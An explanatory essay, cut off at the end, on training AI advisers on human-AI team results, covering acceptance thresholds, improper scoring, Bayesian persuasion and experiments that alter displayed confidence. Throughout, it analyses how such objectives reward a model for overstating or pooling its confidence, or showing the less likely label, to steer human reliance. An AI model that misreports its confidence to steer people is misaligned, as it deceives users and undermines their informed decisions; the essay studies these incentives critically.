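# Does training AI on team results reward it for steering human reliance?

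## What does it mean to train a model on the team's result?

In AI-advised decision making, a model makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram with a program's rating next to the image, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default before approving a loan. The person can follow, adjust or ignore the recommendation, and is responsible for the outcome in each case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that the law may prohibit full automation in such fields, so a person often has to remain involved.

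Developers usually train a model as if it worked alone. They collect past cases with known outcomes, run the model on each, and adjust it to be right more often. They could instead score what the person decides after seeing the model's output. Then a correct recommendation that a radiologist ignores earns nothing.

### Two objectives

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) uses one notation for both ways of scoring. Let x be a case, such as a scan, and y the correct answer. The model's recommendation is m(x), and h(x) is the judgment the person would reach without help. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as an answer gets further from the correct one.

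| Objective | Loss on one case | What it compares with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone objective | ℓ(m(x), y) | The model's own answer |
| Team objective | ℓ(f(x, m(x), h(x)), y) | The person's final decision |

Training under either objective lowers the average loss over many cases. The difference is f, a function that takes the case, the recommendation and the person's own judgment and returns the final decision. A training run scores far more outputs than any clinician could read, so f is usually a stand-in for the person, called a human response model. It can be a fixed rule or a predictor that developers fit to records of how people behaved.

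Models of how people respond to AI advice can be crude. Bansal and colleagues assume that a person accepts the recommendation whenever the model's stated confidence exceeds an acceptance threshold, and otherwise works the case out from scratch. Their objective also penalizes the effort of working a case out, so it rewards saving time as well as making right decisions. Amin and colleagues assume that people keep their own judgment when they feel sure, and otherwise follow the model only with some probability.

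Whatever its form, f makes the training signal depend on the person's behaviour. A change in the model's output changes the predicted reaction, which changes the final decision and therefore the loss. When the person is predicted to ignore the model, small changes in its output don't affect the loss. Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem. Their untrained models were unsure about most cases, so the simulated user solved those cases alone, and small changes to the model made no difference to the score. They had to start from a model that they had already trained for accuracy.

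Training on the team's result can reward a model for getting people to follow it more often, as an invented example shows. A clinician working alone reads 70 scans in 100 correctly. Model A is right on 85, but its output is hesitant and the clinician follows it on only half the scans, chosen without regard to who is right. The team then gets 77.5 scans in 100 right on average. Model B is right on 82, and the clinician follows it on nine scans in ten, which gives 80.8. Model B therefore scores higher on the team objective, even though A is more accurate alone. If A's output led the clinician to follow it on 60 scans in 100 instead of 50, the team would gain 1.5 points, the same gain as raising A's accuracy by three points.

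So the team objective creates an incentive to change how much the clinician follows the model. "Incentive" here means that one behaviour scores better than another, whether or not the model has anything like an intention. In this example the incentive is a good one, because A is better than the clinician, and if A were worse the score would reward less following. But the score rises by the same 1.5 points whether the clinician follows A more because of a clearer explanation or because of an inflated confidence figure.

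### The case for scoring the team

This complication is worth accepting because good recommendations often fail to become good decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people without it (g = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = -0.35, 95% confidence interval -0.52 to -0.18).

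The size of that shortfall is uncertain. Dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks it to -0.20, and results vary widely between experiments. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human checks on their work were small. The finding is more credible because the same three researchers had reached a similar one by conventional means, using a set of studies that hardly overlaps with this one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative systems, and found a shortfall of -0.23.

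In the 2024 analysis, the combination of person and AI beat both when the person alone was better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

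For a team to beat both of its members, as in the bird result, people have to follow the model on the cases it gets right and overrule it on the others. Following it on a random share of cases, as the invented clinician does, always puts the team somewhere between its two members. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling these cases apart, which fits the numbers.

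Training the model on a team objective is one possible response to the shortfall. Another is to teach the people who use it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyzes all 74 papers behind the 2024 figure and reports that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Studies with such feedback had better results, though the evidence is tentative. If that holds up, some of the measured shortfall comes from testing people in short laboratory sessions with an unfamiliar tool. The shortfall would still matter for the many real users who never learn how their cases turned out.

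### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is what a person does with the advice, such as when a radiologist follows the program's rating, adjusts towards it or sets it aside. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define in *Trust in automation* as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A radiologist may trust the program but have no time to open it, or doubt it but follow it because the queue is long. Amin and colleagues combine trust and reliance into one quantity, the probability of following the model, which is convenient in a formula but loses this distinction.

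In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's reported trust does not show whether they rely on a system well. How often a radiologist agrees with the program is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because it includes scans that both would have rated the same anyway. Many researchers therefore count how often people switch to the AI's answer after first giving their own, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes.

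With a first reading on record, four outcomes are possible when the radiologist and the program disagree and one of them is right:

| Radiologist's first reading | Program's rating | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate: kept own reading |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: followed the program |

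Researchers disagree about how to classify the remaining cases. If the radiologist and the program make the same mistake, an older convention described in Raees and Papangelis's review counts this as overreliance, while a newer one excludes the case because the advice changed nothing.

Judging single cases by their outcome can also make sensible reliance look like overreliance. Suppose the program is right on 95% of a certain kind of scan and the radiologist on 80%, and nothing distinguishes the program's errors from its correct answers. Following the program is sensible, yet one scan in twenty will be recorded as possible overreliance. It is better to define reliance by the results a person could expect. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows the AI where that gives the better expected result and doesn't follow it elsewhere. Overreliance is following the AI where the person's own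 judgment could be expected to do better, and underreliance is not following it where the AI could. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) contains a similar test, based on whether the AI or the person performs better.

Both failures occur among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers got 79.7% of scans right when the rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, so these figures do not transfer directly to a clinic.

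*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment with nine readers of brain scans, found that experience gave more protection. False AI findings strongly swayed the inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of the very experienced ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people relied on AI too little, discounting advice that was right.

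To rely on the program appropriately, a radiologist needs some sign of when it is likely to be right. Calibrated confidence provides this because it matches how often the model is right, so 80% of the ratings given with 80% confidence are correct. Lee and See instead use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee calibrated trust, since the radiologist may never look at the confidence figure.

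Neither kind of calibration guarantees better decisions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting results on whether calibrated trust improves performance. It also explains that calibrated trust cannot help when the person and the system tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because choosing well between them then gains nothing.

### What a model can vary

A model has four ways to change how much people rely on it: its answer, its stated confidence, its explanation, and whether it gives any output on a case. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed all four in two trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. On some questions, the players agreed on their own answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with a confidence score and an explanation for each, and then settled on a final answer. On others, the AI teammates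 could answer by themselves unless the players muted them.

An AI's answer affects how much people rely on it by agreeing or disagreeing with what they already think. When one AI teammate repeated a wrong answer that the players had already given, their underreliance rate rose to 64.5%. A confidence score can also raise or destroy reliance. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute it. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But an explanation can increase reliance without being good evidence, because the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, were different from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning.

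In the tournaments, the players muted the model. Developers can also train a model to withhold its recommendation on some cases and hand them to the person, which is called learning to defer.

These teams did better than either the players or the AI agents alone, though the organisers had chosen questions on which each side could make up for the other's weaknesses. In the 2024 meta-analysis, which covered a much wider set of experiments, neither confidence displays nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over unaided people, but only in an exploratory comparison. These averages are weak evidence about confidence displays and explanations that training has selected for their effect on people's decisions.

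A model steers reliance when its outputs change how much people follow it. The term is neutral, since only some steering amounts to manipulation. A low confidence figure that makes a radiologist look again at a doubtful scan steers reliance, and so does a false show of certainty. When a developer trains a model on the team's result, does the objective reward the model for steering reliance? If so, when does that steering help people rely on the model appropriately, and when does it only raise the score?

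## When does the team's result reward something other than honest advice?

A model can change how often people follow its advice without being dishonest. If it reports how likely its answer is to be right, people can use that probability to decide how much to rely on it, and this may already produce the best team result. Bansal and colleagues describe a human-AI team simple enough that we can check this with arithmetic.

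### The acceptance threshold

The person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −β, where β is at least 1. Solving the case alone also subtracts λ for time and effort, whether or not the answer is right. When solving cases alone, the person gets the same share a right for every kind of case.

| | Final decision is right | Final decision is wrong |
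|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the recommendation | 1 | −β |
| Person solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Suppose the model states a confidence of q and the person takes it at face value. Accepting then brings 1 with probability q and −β otherwise, which averages (1 + β)q − β. Solving averages (1 + β)a − β − λ. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, c. It equals the person's own accuracy minus a discount for the effort saved by accepting, and the discount shrinks as the penalty for a mistake grows. For a person who is always right, with an effort penalty of 0.5 and a mistake penalty of 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the mistake penalty is 5, the threshold is about 0.92. If the mistake penalty stays at 1 but the person is right on only 80% of cases, the threshold is 0.55.

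Training changes a model by following the slope of its score. Below the threshold the score is flat, so once a model becomes unsure about a case, training does not push it back above the threshold. For the same reason, Bansal and colleagues could not start from an untrained model.

The examples below use a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the values from Bansal and colleagues' main experiments. Solving is then always worth 0.5. Accepting an answer with a true chance p of being right is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the two are worth the same at p = 0.75.

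### A score that pays for false certainty

During training, the developers know the correct answer to each case, so they could score an accepted recommendation 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues instead score it 2h − 1, where h is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. They call the resulting measure expected team utility and use its negative as the training loss.

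When a case has two possible answers, one of which has an 80% chance of being right, a model can score worse by honestly stating 80% than by understating or overstating its confidence. If it states 80%, it puts 0.8 on the correct answer four times in five, scoring 0.6, and 0.2 on it otherwise, scoring −0.6, for an average of 0.36. If it states anything below 75%, the person solves the case and the score is 0.5. If it states 100%, it scores 1 or −1, which averages 0.6.

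Bansal and colleagues do not work through this example, but it uses only their formula. The table adds a case with a true chance of 0.7 and a column for the true value of the person's decisions.

| True chance the answer is right | Stated confidence | What the person does | Score under expected team utility | Real average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | Accepts | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Below 75% | Solves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
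| 0.8 | 100% | Accepts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 70% | Solves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 100% | Accepts | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An accepted answer with true chance p and stated confidence q scores (2p − 1)(2q − 1) on average. If the answer is more likely right than wrong, this score rises with q up to 100%. At 100% it equals 2p − 1, the real value of accepting, which beats solving only when p is above 0.75. So the loss rewards false certainty in exactly the cases where the person is right to accept.

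The honest report scores 0.36 because the formula assumes the person picks the 80% answer only 80% of the time and the other answer the rest of the time. Someone who did that would be right in 68% of such cases and earn 0.36. Real people who accept a recommendation always pick the recommended answer, which earns 0.6. Stating 100% raises the score because the formula then assumes the person always picks that answer, though people who accept the recommendation would do so anyway.

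The formula also penalizes honest models. An honest report scores less than 0.5 whenever p is below about 0.85, so when p is between 0.75 and 0.85, the loss is lower when the person solves cases they would do better to accept. Training can also encourage too much reliance. If the model states 80% confidence in an answer that has only a 0.6 chance of being correct, its average score is 0.12, which rises to 0.2 as the stated confidence goes to 100%. The model could score 0.5, the best result, by stating a confidence low enough to make the person solve the case. But at 80% the score rises with stated confidence, so training that follows the slope makes the model more overconfident.

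The reward here lacks a property that statisticians call properness. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls it strictly proper if no other report does as well. Log-loss, a standard loss for training a model on its own answers, is strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Someone who believes an outcome is 80% likely has an average loss of 0.50 for stating 80%, 0.93 for stating 99%, and infinity for stating 100%.

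A score that rises in a straight line with the probability on the true outcome is not proper, meaning that it doesn't always reward honest probabilities. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that, for events that either happen or don't, a forecaster under such a score does best by stating 100% if they think the event more likely than not, and 0% otherwise. Expected team utility has this straight-line form above the acceptance threshold. So switching from standalone training with log-loss to this team objective removes an incentive for honest confidence.

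On average, the measure rewards exaggerated confidence because the score in each case grows at a constant rate with the model's confidence in the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues, however, write that the measure "incentivizes systems that output a calibrated belief" because the score grows with that confidence.

The false certainty changes nothing in Bansal and colleagues' model only because the modelled person has no information besides the confidence figure. That person accepts at 80% and at 100%, and earns 0.6 either way. Suppose instead that a clinician takes a quick look at the scan, which doesn't lower the score, that such looks are right 70% of the time, and that this one contradicts the AI. If the AI's 80% is honest and the two make mistakes independently, its answer now has a 63% chance of being right. The clinician should solve the case, which is worth 0.5, rather than accept,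 which is worth 0.26. If the AI displayed 100%, a clinician who believed it would accept anyway. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident advice without further thought can be dangerous in real settings.

### What happened in the experiments

Bansal and colleagues compared models trained with log-loss to models trained on expected team utility, using two artificial datasets and four real ones covering credit decisions, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They also computed empirical team utility, which uses the payoff table to score each final decision by whether it is right. No people took part, and a simulated user applied the threshold. The results for the simpler, linear models are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

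| Dataset | Accuracy after log-loss training | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in expected team utility | Change in empirical team utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 75.4% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Artificial, two moons | 88.5% | −2.0 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
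| Artificial, built to illustrate the idea | 85.8% | −16.5 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

The models lost between 0.4 and 24.7 points of standalone accuracy, and small neural networks on the same data lost between 0 and 24.4. This loss is not a fault in itself, because the model's answer doesn't matter on cases the person will solve anyway. A simple model may do better on the cases where people will accept its answer by doing worse on the others. This trade is the paper's main idea, and it worked on the artificial dataset that illustrates it, where the payoffs from actual decisions also rose.

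Training for team utility raised expected team utility in ten of twelve comparisons across both kinds of model, but it lowered empirical team utility in nine, including all eight on real data. To check whether imperfect training caused this, Bansal and colleagues cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model. Expected utility then rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility still fell on five. They attribute this to a mismatch between training losses and evaluation measures that is common in machine learning. An improper score would produce the same pattern, though the experiments do not isolate that cause.

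The FICO result shows how much the choice of score matters. The retrained model became unsure about every case, so the simulated user solved them all and earned 0.5. Bansal and colleagues think this may be sensible, because the more accurate model had an expected team utility of only 0.487, less than people earn alone. But its empirical team utility, which uses the payoffs that decisions would really bring, was 0.575, so retraining removed a real benefit. The reoffending data showed a smaller loss, from 0.520 to 0.5. A plausible reason is that the training loss penalizes honest reports between 75% and 85%. It would have given an even greater reward for 100% confidence on only the cases worth accepting, but a linear model can't easily become certain about those cases alone.

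When the person was assumed to solve only 80% of cases correctly, the linear models for FICO and reoffending no longer came to have low confidence on every case. Solving a case is then worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the team can gain much more by following the model.

### Scoring only the outcome

Empirical team utility avoids the problem with the straight-line score. If the AI has a 0.8 chance of being right, any stated confidence of 75% or more leads the person to accept its answer, which scores 0.6, and any lower figure scores 0.5. If the chance is 0.7, an honest 70% leads the person to solve the case themselves, which scores 0.5, while overstating it to 75% or more scores 0.4. An honest figure therefore never scores lower than a false one, but a harmless exaggeration, such as stating 100% when the true chance is 80%, scores just as high.

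Brehmer and Gneiting describe a general reason for this. A score is always proper if it rates a forecast by how well the action that would be best if the forecast were true turns out. Empirical team utility is such a score as long as the simulated person takes the best action for the payoffs that the score counts. It is then proper but not strictly proper, like the ordinary error rate, which ignores how confident each prediction was.

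What this kind of team objective rewards therefore depends heavily on the person. Suppose someone distrusts computers and accepts an answer only when the model states at least 90% confidence, though a threshold of 75% would serve them best. If the model honestly states 80%, they solve the case themselves, which earns 0.5. If it overstates its confidence as 90% or more, they accept its answer, which earns 0.6, a gain of 0.1 per case. If the threshold is too low, say 60%, understating raises the score instead. When an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 70% leads the person to accept it, which earns 0.4. Stating a figure below 60% leads them to solve the case, which earns 0.5.

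In both examples the misreport improves the decision, provided the payoffs are right. Suppose the designer has overestimated the person's effort cost, and λ is really 0.1. Solving a case is then worth 0.9, and the person should accept only above 95%. A model that overstates 80% as 90% still gains 0.1 per case in training, because the training score uses λ = 0.5. But the person loses 0.3 per case, since they accept an answer worth 0.6 when they could have earned 0.9 by solving the case.

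The designer cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these situations they are in. A threshold of 0.9 is a mistake for someone whose effort cost is 0.5 and exactly right for someone whose effort cost is 0.2, but the two look the same in the records of what people accepted. A designer who assumes the wrong cost will see reasonable caution as a bias to correct, and the training score will make the correction look successful. Bansal and colleagues warn that misjudged costs can still lead to serious mistakes under their method, and they call for continually estimating both costs and user behaviour.

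### When honest advice is already best

Under some conditions, a team objective cannot reward any other output more than full, honest disclosure. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. If someone could produce one source of information about a question by scrambling another, without learning anything more about the truth, then the unscrambled source is at least as useful for every decision and every set of payoffs, because anyone who has it can scramble it themselves.

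Everything a model displays about a case comes from its own estimate, so any other message can at best relabel that estimate and at worst lose information. If a model shows 100% for both its 80% and its 99% cases, the person can no longer tell them apart. If it always showed 95% for 80% and people had learned this, they could translate it back without losing anything.

Blackwell's theorem shows that honest disclosure is best for the person. Whether it is also best for the party that controls the information depends on that party's goals. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses in advance what a receiver will learn. The receiver knows the sender's rule and draws the correct conclusions from it. A trained model resembles this sender because training fixes a rule for turning cases into outputs before anyone uses the model. Users are less like the receiver,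 because few of them know the rule.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, so if the prosecutor orders an investigation that reveals everything, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant it points to is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, even though the prosecutor reports every result truthfully and the judge knows how the investigation works.

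Kamenica and Gentzkow find the sender's best rule by plotting the sender's average payoff against the receiver's belief. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), full disclosure is best. The curve always has this shape when both parties have the same payoffs. In Bansal and colleagues' team, the curve is flat at 0.5 until the person's belief that the model is right reaches 75%, and then climbs to 1. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right in half the cases and a 90% chance in the other half. If it reports these chances separately, the person solves the 60% cases for an average payoff of 0.5 and accepts the model's answer in the 90% cases for 0.8, which averages 0.65 overall. If it reports 75% for every case, the average is 0.5 whether the person solves the cases or accepts the model's answers.

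This argument concerns one person whose decision affects nobody else. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists cases where holding back information helps even though everyone is rational. For example, Google may be able to reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy traffic information, because each driver's best route depends on where the others go. An adviser that many people use at once may face the same situation.

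With a single person, honest advice is best only if four conditions hold: the score is proper, it counts the person's real payoffs, the person responds well to honest information, and the channel between model and person can carry that information. Expected team utility is an improper score, so it creates an incentive to misreport even when the other conditions hold. A developer can fix this by changing the formula, but the other conditions concern people and interfaces and are harder to fix.

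#### Which user errors matter

A mistaken user does not always create an incentive to misreport. The person with a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.75 goes wrong only when the true chance lies between the two. Otherwise they act correctly on an honest report, so misreporting gains nothing. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about receivers who misunderstand how two aspects of a question are connected. Truthful disclosure remains the sender's best policy wherever the two parties' preferences agree, whether or not the receiver is naive. The misunderstanding matters only when their preferences conflict, where it helps the sender if it makes the receiver overestimate how often they agree and can help the receiver if it makes them underestimate it.

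Bansal and colleagues suggest making their simulated user less rational by having it accept confident recommendations with a fixed probability, such as 0.7. That lowers the team's payoff but creates no incentive to overstate, because the user is as likely to accept at 80% as at 100%. The incentive appears when acceptance rises gradually with the stated confidence. Suppose a person's chance of accepting a recommendation equals its stated confidence. For an answer with a true chance of 0.8, stating 80% scores 0.58 and stating 100% scores 0.6. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.43 and stating 50% scores 0.45. The score therefore rewards raising high figures and lowering low ones, which brings the person's gradual response closer to the sharp threshold that would serve them best. Researchers have tested this idea by letting a model alter the confidence it shows.

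#### Payoffs that differ from the person's

If the score counts the wrong payoffs, it can reward steering even when the person makes no mistakes. Suppose again that the designer assumes an effort cost of 0.5 when it is really 0.1, but this time the person has the correct threshold, 0.95, and knows exactly how the model behaves. Suppose also that the model's answer is certain to be right in three cases out of four and has a 0.8 chance of being right in the fourth.

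| What the model shows | What the person does | Average training score | Person's real average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 80%, as appropriate | Accepts the certain cases, solves the others | 0.875 | 0.975 |
| 95% on every case | Accepts every case | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Showing 95% on every case earns the most reward in training, though it leaves the person 0.075 worse off per case. Like the prosecutor, the model mixes doubtful cases with certain ones until the average is just high enough for the person to accept. A test of calibration alone would not detect this, because answers shown at 95% are right 95% of the time.

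The person's knowledge still protects them to some extent. Without a model they would solve every case and earn 0.9, so the mixing takes away the benefit of advice but leaves them no worse off. By contrast, the user who took an inflated 90% at face value earned 0.6 on a case where solving it alone would have earned 0.9. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly write that if persuasion systematically harms people, this suggests that those people are not fully rational.

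Honesty can be the best policy even when goals don't match perfectly. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions research for a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist's preferred policy depends partly on the truth and partly on a fixed bias. The lobbyist does best by revealing everything if the truth has more than half the weight, however extreme the bias is, and by revealing nothing if it has less than half. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that closer alignment can reduce how much the sender reveals, because a receiver who is already inclined to act as the sender wishes needs less information to do it. So a designer can't assume that making the payoffs in the score slightly more accurate will make the model's advice slightly more honest.

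#### A channel that is too narrow

Honest disclosure also requires an interface that lets the model report its confidence. Suppose a screen can show only "benign" or "suspicious". The clinician accepts every "benign" and examines every "suspicious" scan, with the same payoffs as before. On a scan that has a 0.6 chance of being benign, showing "benign" earns 0.2 on average, because the clinician accepts it and is wrong two times in five. Showing "suspicious" earns 0.5, because the clinician examines the scan. The score therefore rewards the model for showing the answer that is less likely to be right.

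This incentive disappears if the screen shows a confidence figure. The model could show "benign, 60%", and a clinician with a threshold of 0.75 would still examine the scan. Without the figure, the label has to serve as both an answer and a signal of whether to look. The result may be good for patients, and clinicians who know the rule would read "suspicious" as a request to check. But the model's standalone accuracy falls, and a clinician who takes the label literally will believe the model found signs of disease when it only had low confidence that the scan was benign.

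## What happens when a model may change the confidence it shows?

When a person follows good advice too rarely, a team objective can reward overstated confidence, as the arithmetic of the acceptance threshold showed. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this with real people. They kept the AI's answers the same and changed only the confidence shown next to them, choosing the change that a model of human behaviour predicted would lead to the best final answers.

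### Training the display

Participants answered two-choice questions in four tasks: which period a painting comes from, which US city a photo shows, whether a Reddit comment is sarcastic, and whether someone in census data earns more than $50,000 a year. They first moved a pointer along a scale with one answer at each end, so its distance from the middle showed their confidence. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. Their pay rose with confidence in a right answer and fell with confidence in a wrong one.

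The "AI" was an average of the answers that earlier participants had given without help. It was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.074 between stated confidence and accuracy. Such an average tends to have low confidence on questions that people find hard. A real model can also be confidently wrong on questions that people find easy, and the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to those errors.

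The researchers built their human response model from almost 7,900 answers by 246 US participants. About half the time, people didn't change their response after seeing the advice, so the model has two stages. One small neural network predicts whether the person will react, and a second predicts how far the pointer will move if they do. Both use the person's confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the two agree, and facts such as age, education and familiarity with AI. In data kept back for testing, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer.

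The display itself has only two adjustable numbers, α and β. If c is the original confidence in the recommended answer, its log-odds are L = ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 0 at 50% and grows with c. The display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β)).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 shows the model's original confidence. A larger α widens the gap in shown confidence between confident and unsure advice, and β sets the lowest confidence that can be shown. When both are 1, the confidence shown is never below 73%, an original 60% is shown as 80%, and an original 75% is shown as 89%. Neither setting changes the recommended answer.

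To choose α and β, the researchers ran the recorded cases through the display and then through the human response model, which they now kept fixed. If p is the predicted chance that the person reacts, the expected loss on a case is

(1 − p) × loss of the first response + p × loss of the predicted revised response.

Training adjusted α and β to reduce log-loss. The resulting β was large, so even very unsure advice appeared fairly confident.

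Log-loss is strictly proper, so the flaw in Bansal and colleagues' formula cannot explain this result. Here the model is rewarded for overstating its confidence because of how people respond to honest figures.

### What the altered confidence did

The researchers recruited about 50 new US participants for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the altered advice. Altered advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks, and people reacted to it 3.3 percentage points more often on average. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and census data, where it was right 78% of the time.

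They then showed the same altered advice to UK participants, 50 per task. Final accuracy was higher than with the original advice, by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the pooled US and UK data (p = 0.009). Each group had about 25 people, so the figures for single tasks are imprecise. The UK test also used only the two tasks with the most accurate advice, so it doesn't show that the method works with less accurate advice.

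The human response model is based on people who were less accurate than the advice on every task. Seeing the advice closed only part of that gap, which left room to improve.

| Task | People alone | Advice alone | People after seeing the original advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

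People underused good advice, and showing more confidence got them to use it more. One possible reason for the underuse is that they overrated themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. That description fits one of the cases Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse in theory, in which a person takes advice only when its confidence exceeds their own by ten points.

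Suppose this person is 70% sure of their answers to some group of questions, and is right 70% of the time. If the advice is right 75% of the time and the display shows 75%, they ignore the advice. If the display shows 89% instead, they follow it and gain five points of accuracy. But the same adjustment raises 60% to just over 80%, so they also follow advice that is right only 60% of the time, and lose ten points. The adjustment helps this person overall only if the 75% questions come up more than twice as often as the 60% questions.

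In their theoretical analysis, Vodrahalli and colleagues avoid the loss by letting the change in displayed confidence depend on the person's own confidence. The display they tested doesn't take the person's confidence into account and raises the confidence shown for good and bad advice alike. In simulations, its benefit fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

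A side experiment with 100 people judging paintings suggests that the trained display worked mostly by getting people to follow the advice more often. Some participants saw a marker near the end of the scale for every painting, which removed all information about how sure the AI was. After adjusting for people's first responses, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this fixed marker, 28.5 with the trained display and 19.0 with the original one. When the advice is right 90% of the time and people are right 64% of the time, always following it is a good rule. It would be a poor rule for an expert who is as accurate as the AI, and the researchers tested no experts.

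They agree that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user, and call their methods "not currently suitable for practical use". They think a usable version would need an accurate model of human behaviour. Nobody can model an individual perfectly, and they leave open whether developers can build a robust enough model and allow for its errors. Whether overstating confidence for someone's own good amounts to manipulation is a separate question.

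In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues altered the confidence a model showed using a fixed rule from prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system shows 90% when the true chance is 80%. They tested this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain and 175 people deciding on loans. Calibrating the model barely changed behaviour. Adding the prospect-theory correction made people's decisions follow the predictions more closely, but their reported trust in the model stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on trust surveys would have missed the change. The experiment measured how closely people followed the predictions and doesn't establish that their decisions got better.

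### When false confidence hurts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect on a similar task. Their 126 participants chose which of three US cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 70% of photos in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos and a survey, participants judged 30 more without learning whether they were right. A second experiment with another 126 people added feedback during practice and a warning about the AI's confidence.

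| Average stated confidence | Accuracy gained from the advice, no warning | Accuracy gained, with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
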